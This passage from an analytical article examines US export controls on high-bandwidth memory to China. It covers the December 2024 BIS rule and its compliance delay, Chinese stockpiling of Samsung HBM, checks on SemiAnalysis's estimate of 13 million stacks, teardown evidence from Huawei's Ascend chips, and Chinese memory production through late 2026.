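BIS says it excludes HBM already inside a processor because it considers the existing controls on processors sufficient. Its concern is HBM sold separately, which a Chinese company could use to build an accelerator. Attaching a stack to a die that manages the memory's connections isn't enough to qualify for the exclusion, because the rule still treats that combination as HBM.

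The exclusion could be exploited by packaging the memory with a simple processor that serves mainly as a carrier for it. The AI Frontiers article *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) criticises the exclusion for this reason and cites reports that companies shipped stacks to China this way. The legality of such a product would depend partly on whether processing was really its main function.

### What was legal before the deadline

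The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. A separate provision let shipments that were aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025 to fill an actual order continue under the old rules if they arrived by 3 February, so some stacks could legally reach China after 31 December.

Until 31 December, Samsung could sell HBM to most Chinese companies without a US licence. BIS already restricted some buyers and uses, but CSIS judged that these restrictions did not limit China's HBM supply to a strategically significant degree. In mid-December, a Chinese company that knew the ban was coming could generally still buy Aquabolt or Flashbolt legally.

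Direct sales of Samsung's HBM to Huawei already needed a US licence years before the general rule for China of December 2024. The 2020 controls that cut Huawei off from TSMC applied because TSMC used US equipment. In August 2020, the US government extended them to chips designed by companies other than Huawei, if the seller knew that Huawei would buy them or use them in its products. These controls cover Samsung's memory because Samsung also uses US equipment.

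CSIS wrote in December 2024 that Huawei was getting its HBM from the three big manufacturers, most notably Samsung. That alone would not prove that Samsung had broken the rules, because the restriction depends on what the seller knew. A Chinese company not under such restrictions could have bought the stacks and passed them on, though transferring them to Huawei could itself have been a violation.

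### The argument over the delay

Critics argue that the US government gave Chinese buyers far too much warning. AI Frontiers describes nine months of signals that HBM controls were coming, then another month between the announcement and the compliance date, and links both periods to reports of bulk buying. It recommends giving as little notice as possible of future controls, even if some allies have not agreed to them.

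Schneider raised this objection on the day of the announcement, predicting in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Schneider was recording a podcast with Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who each explained part of the delay.

Allen explained that export controls fail if companies in other countries replace the US suppliers. The government therefore negotiates with its allies, with US industry and among its own departments, which has meant about one major update a year. Allen still considered the late release a serious problem, because Chinese companies were stockpiling in the meantime.

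Patel defended the extra month on commercial grounds. Nvidia could sell its AI chips to other customers when the US government restricted them, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E. Samsung had the most to lose, as Patel put China's share of its HBM sales at about 30%, while Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, put it at 20% of HBM revenue in 2024.

The need for allied agreement was a stronger reason to delay controls on chipmaking equipment than on HBM. Japan and the Netherlands have important equipment makers and their own export controls, and BIS exempted many shipments from both countries. But three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. One of them, Micron, is American, and the foreign direct product rule gave the United States a legal claim to regulate the other two. BIS could probably have restricted HBM earlier in a separate rule, though this would have caused some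 diplomatic friction with South Korea.

The law did not require the additional month either. BIS notes in the rule that it is exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date. When explaining the equipment controls, BIS said the staggered dates would give companies time to classify their products and prepare. That is reasonable for a complicated rule but less convincing for HBM, since BIS had already stated that every stack in production was covered. Patel comes close to conceding the critics' point, because Samsung could use the month to clear its inventory only by selling it to China.

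### Changes up to December 2026

The HBM control was still in place in November 2026. The exception's limit of 3.3 was also unchanged in the version on BIS's website, which was last updated in February 2025. The main changes since 2024 concern finished processors.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) made it harder to pass off a powerful processor as a harmless one. Chip factories must now presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a low transistor count. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the limit is 30 billion transistors for a packaged chip with HBM and higher for one without.

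A year later BIS relaxed its policy on some finished accelerators for China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now reviews licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of normally refusing them. The law firm Pillsbury lists the limits as a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A Chinese company now has a reasonable chance of getting a licence for an H200, which contains HBM3E, but would normally be refused one for a separate stack of Aquabolt from 2018.

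The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for AI chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement does not apply to separate HBM stacks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which gives it authority over Samsung's memory.

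## Chinese purchases before the ban and Huawei's Ascend chips

Chinese companies began buying more of Samsung's HBM early in 2024, most of a year before the ban. Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), an early account published by Reuters in August, relies on three unnamed sources. They listed Huawei, Baidu and the internet company Tencent among the buyers, along with satellite manufacturers and a chip-design startup, Haawking. A week before that story, Reuters had reported that the US government was preparing controls that would probably cover HBM.

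The buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, the generation that Huawei's 910B and 910C use, and Samsung was the obvious seller. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK hynix had already sold all its HBM for 2024. Samsung had more to spare because its newer stacks were still struggling to pass Nvidia's tests.

The Reuters story relies on one source each for two of its main claims, that China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024 and that Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips. A teardown later supported the claim about Huawei. The sources gave no total for the stockpile, and Reuters said its volume and value were hard to estimate. Samsung and SK hynix declined to comment, and Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Haawking did not respond.

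### China's share of Samsung's HBM sales

By December 2024, many reports put China's share at about 20%. *Latest US chip ban on China creates a big headache for Samsung* (Farooqui, 2024) gave this figure the day after the US announcement and added that Samsung mainly sold HBM2 and HBM2E in China. In January, *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in first quarter* (Lee and Jin) attributed the same figure to analysts. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, still reported about 30% in December but noted that some analyses gave a lower figure.

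Both figures could be right. The 30% covers the first half of 2024, while the 20% has no stated period, and the Chinese share would have dropped if Samsung's sales to other customers grew faster later in the year. Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* reports that Samsung also supplied memory for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and analysts may differ on whether to count that memory as a Chinese sale.

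Samsung (2025) reported record memory revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024 and gave higher HBM sales as one of the reasons, but did not mention China. The Korea Times (2025) reported from the earnings call that HBM revenue was about 1.9 times the previous quarter's, though slightly below expectations, partly for geopolitical reasons. The increase could reflect a rush of Chinese orders or rising sales of newer memory to customers elsewhere.

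On the same call, Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, warned of "temporary restrictions" on HBM sales in the first quarter of 2025. Kim blamed both the US export rules and a shift in demand among major customers towards improved HBM, so a fall in sales after the ban would be a poor measure of how much China had been buying. Samsung's HBM business has since recovered, and its share of global HBM revenue reached 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint.

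### The estimate of 13 million stacks

The most widely quoted count of the stockpile comes from SemiAnalysis. In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before any ban. In September Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, gave a breakdown:

| Part of the estimate | Stacks |
|---|---|
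| Samsung, between the announcement and the deadline in December 2024 | 7.0 million |
| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 million |
| Other suppliers and other methods of shipment | 1.6 million |
| **Total** | **13.0 million** |

The April article describes the 13 million stacks as Huawei's, while the September article describes them as China's. The difference greatly affects how many Ascend chips the memory could equip, because Huawei can't use a stack owned by Baidu, for example, unless Baidu sells it.

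It is also unclear when Samsung exported the 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues first say it did so in the month between the announcement and the deadline, then write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If the figure covers October to December, Chinese companies may have bought many of the stacks before the announcement, in which case the extra month did less damage than critics of the delay believe. Seven million stacks of eight dies contain 56 million memory dies, so Samsung would probably have needed a large inventory to ship them all in December.

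AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million stacks to Samsung: 6 million that Huawei and Baidu bought during the nine months of warnings, plus the 7 million. It appears to have calculated the 6 million by subtracting the 7 million from SemiAnalysis's total, which would wrongly attribute to Samsung the 1.6 million stacks that came from elsewhere. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) quotes the 13 million from SemiAnalysis, so the press reports don't independently confirm the number. Samsung refused to confirm anything about its customers.

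Samsung's annual accounts allow a rough check, although they don't separate HBM from other products. The Korea Times reports that the company's sales in China rose 53.8% in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won, and that analysts widely attributed the rise to HBM stockpiling. The increase was 22.7 trillion won, or about $16 billion. For HBM to account for the whole increase, Samsung would have had to sell its 11.4 million stacks for about $1,400 each.

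That price seems far too high. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least about $143 each. At that price, 11.4 million stacks would bring in $1.6 billion, a tenth of the increase, and even at three times the price they would account for less than a third. Samsung's average memory price rose by about 63% that year, which would have pushed up its Chinese sales even without stockpiling. The accounts fit SemiAnalysis's estimate, but they would also fit a much smaller one.

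### Stacks bought and stacks used

A 910C has eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1,625,000 chips, which matches the 1.6 million in both SemiAnalysis articles. The calculation assumes that every stack is the right type, goes to Huawei and ends up in a working chip. An 8 GB Aquabolt stack, for example, can't replace one of the 910C's 16 GB stacks, and Farooqui and DIGITIMES both include HBM2 in Samsung's sales to China.

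SemiAnalysis's production estimates imply that Huawei used far fewer stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The table below counts all the others as 910Bs with four stacks each.

| Ascend shipments | Chips | Stacks per chip | Stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all models | 507,000 | 4 | 2.0 million |
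| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 8 | 5.2 million |
| 2025, other models | 152,000 | 4 | 0.6 million |
| **Total** | **1,312,000** | | **7.9 million** |

Some of the 2024 chips may have been 910Cs. If almost half were, the total number of stacks used would rise to 8.9 million. That would still leave 4 to 5 million, enough for at least another 500,000 910Cs. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

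A shortage of processors can't explain the difference, because SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had enough to make 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 if it had also had enough memory. Even if all of these had been 910Cs, they would have used 9.4 million stacks. Adding the 2024 chips brings the total to between 11.4 and 12.4 million stacks, which the stockpile could in theory have supplied.

Packaging losses could explain much of the gap. Attaching memory to a processor sometimes fails, and a failed package can waste all eight stacks. Patel and colleagues assume that Chinese yields, meaning the share of products that work, are below those of the leading foreign companies, but the 1.6 million figure does not account for packaging losses. AI Frontiers uses a packaging yield of 70% when it estimates China's future output. At that rate, Huawei would have needed 11.2 to 12.7 million stacks for the Ascends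 it shipped, nearly all of the 13 million. But 70% is an assumption, and Huawei has not published its yield.

Other chip designers took some of the memory too. SamMobile (2025) reported that Samsung makes Baidu's Kunlun P800 accelerator and that the chip contains Samsung's HBM. Baidu's chip subsidiary had reportedly bought more than three years' supply of processor dies from Samsung, so it would make sense to stockpile memory for them. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) lists Huawei and three other designers of AI chips in China, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, among companies that raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. These three evidently compete for the same scarce memory, although the price rises don't show whether they had a share of the 2024 stockpile.

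The gap may also come from errors in the estimates, since a difference of a few million stacks would remove it. Still, 13 million stacks is a sensible amount for Huawei to have wanted. In April, Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had provided 2.9 million processor dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs over two years. Those chips would need 11.6 million stacks.

### The physical evidence from the 910C

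The best evidence that Samsung's memory reached Huawei is TechInsights' 2025 teardown, which found Samsung's HBM2E in some 910C chips and SK hynix's in others. It supports the account of the single Reuters source who a year earlier had described Samsung memory in Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis's view that Samsung was not the only manufacturer whose stacks ended up in China.

GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* reports that both companies responded to the finding by stressing that they had not done business with Huawei since the 2020 restrictions. SK hynix said it ended all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions, and Samsung said it "continues to strictly comply" with export rules.

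If these statements are true, Huawei must have got nearly all its HBM2E from other companies. Both manufacturers launched HBM2E in 2020, and the US government tightened its controls on Huawei that August, so they had too little time to sell Huawei millions of stacks directly. Patel and colleagues describe an indirect route, in which Samsung sold the memory to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei.

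The teardown can't confirm that route. It shows who made a stack but not who first bought it, and a Flashbolt stack sold legally in 2022 could look just like one that arrived after the ban. The memory that TechInsights found in a 910C may have come from the stockpile, as GMX suggests.

The history of the processor dies in the same chips is equally uncertain. TSMC told reporters that the dies came from wafers it made before September 2020, when it stopped supplying Huawei. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei later got around the restrictions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. As with the memory, establishing when and how Huawei obtained a part requires sales or shipping records.

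### Reports of shipments after the ban

Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Samsung memory had continued to reach China inside co-packaged chips, which the US rule classifies by their processors. By September, revenue at the companies involved had returned to normal, which led them to believe that this trade had ended. Revenue can change for other reasons, however, and they warned that there could be other sources.

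In November 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that such shipments were continuing. Its sources were smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the company's supply chain, according to a summary in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

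The evidence for this trade is thin. The Information acknowledged that its extent was unclear, and Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the report contains no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Reuters offers some support, citing two unnamed people who said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly look for HBM through unofficial channels and can pay several times the normal price. These reports make it likely that some memory got through, but they don't show how much to add to the 13 million.

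### Memory for Chinese accelerators in late 2026

SemiAnalysis forecast that the stockpile would run out by the end of 2025, but this cannot be confirmed without knowing how much memory Huawei and the other buyers still hold. AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026 that Huawei still mainly used stockpiled HBM from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK hynix. On 27 November 2026, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) described foreign supplies in China as diminishing, which suggests that some remained. SemiAnalysis seems to have been right about the shortage, since Reuters reported in October that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase output.

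Any remaining Flashbolt will be of little use for Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the chip is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Huawei would need 18 Flashbolt stacks to reach that capacity and 24 to reach that bandwidth. Eight twelve-die HBM3E stacks, at 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s each, would meet both figures.

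The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers that its 960DT chip will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If the report is accurate, that memory can't be the HBM2E that Chinese companies bought in 2024. They would need much newer stacks, which Samsung and SK hynix can't sell to them separately without a US licence.

Huawei is also trying to replace foreign memory with its own. It says the Ascend 950 uses HBM it developed itself, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that Huawei ships this memory without naming the source. In February 2027, Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the stacks that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. TechNode, citing a Bloomberg report, adds that it is not known how close the design is to commercial production.

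China's main hope for producing HBM in large volumes is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's biggest DRAM maker. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million stacks from all Chinese manufacturers, enough for about 600,000 accelerators after packaging losses. AI Frontiers gives the 7 million figure in "dies", but its arithmetic works only if they are stacks.

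Even the lower forecast now looks optimistic. Downing wrote on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT has started making HBM3E in small quantities. Two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of it is usable, compared with around 70% for SK hynix, so CXMT has to make roughly two to four times as much memory for the same usable output. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests.

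CXMT was due to begin limited production by the end of 2026. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design arm, are testing CXMT's HBM3E with their processors and could use it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.
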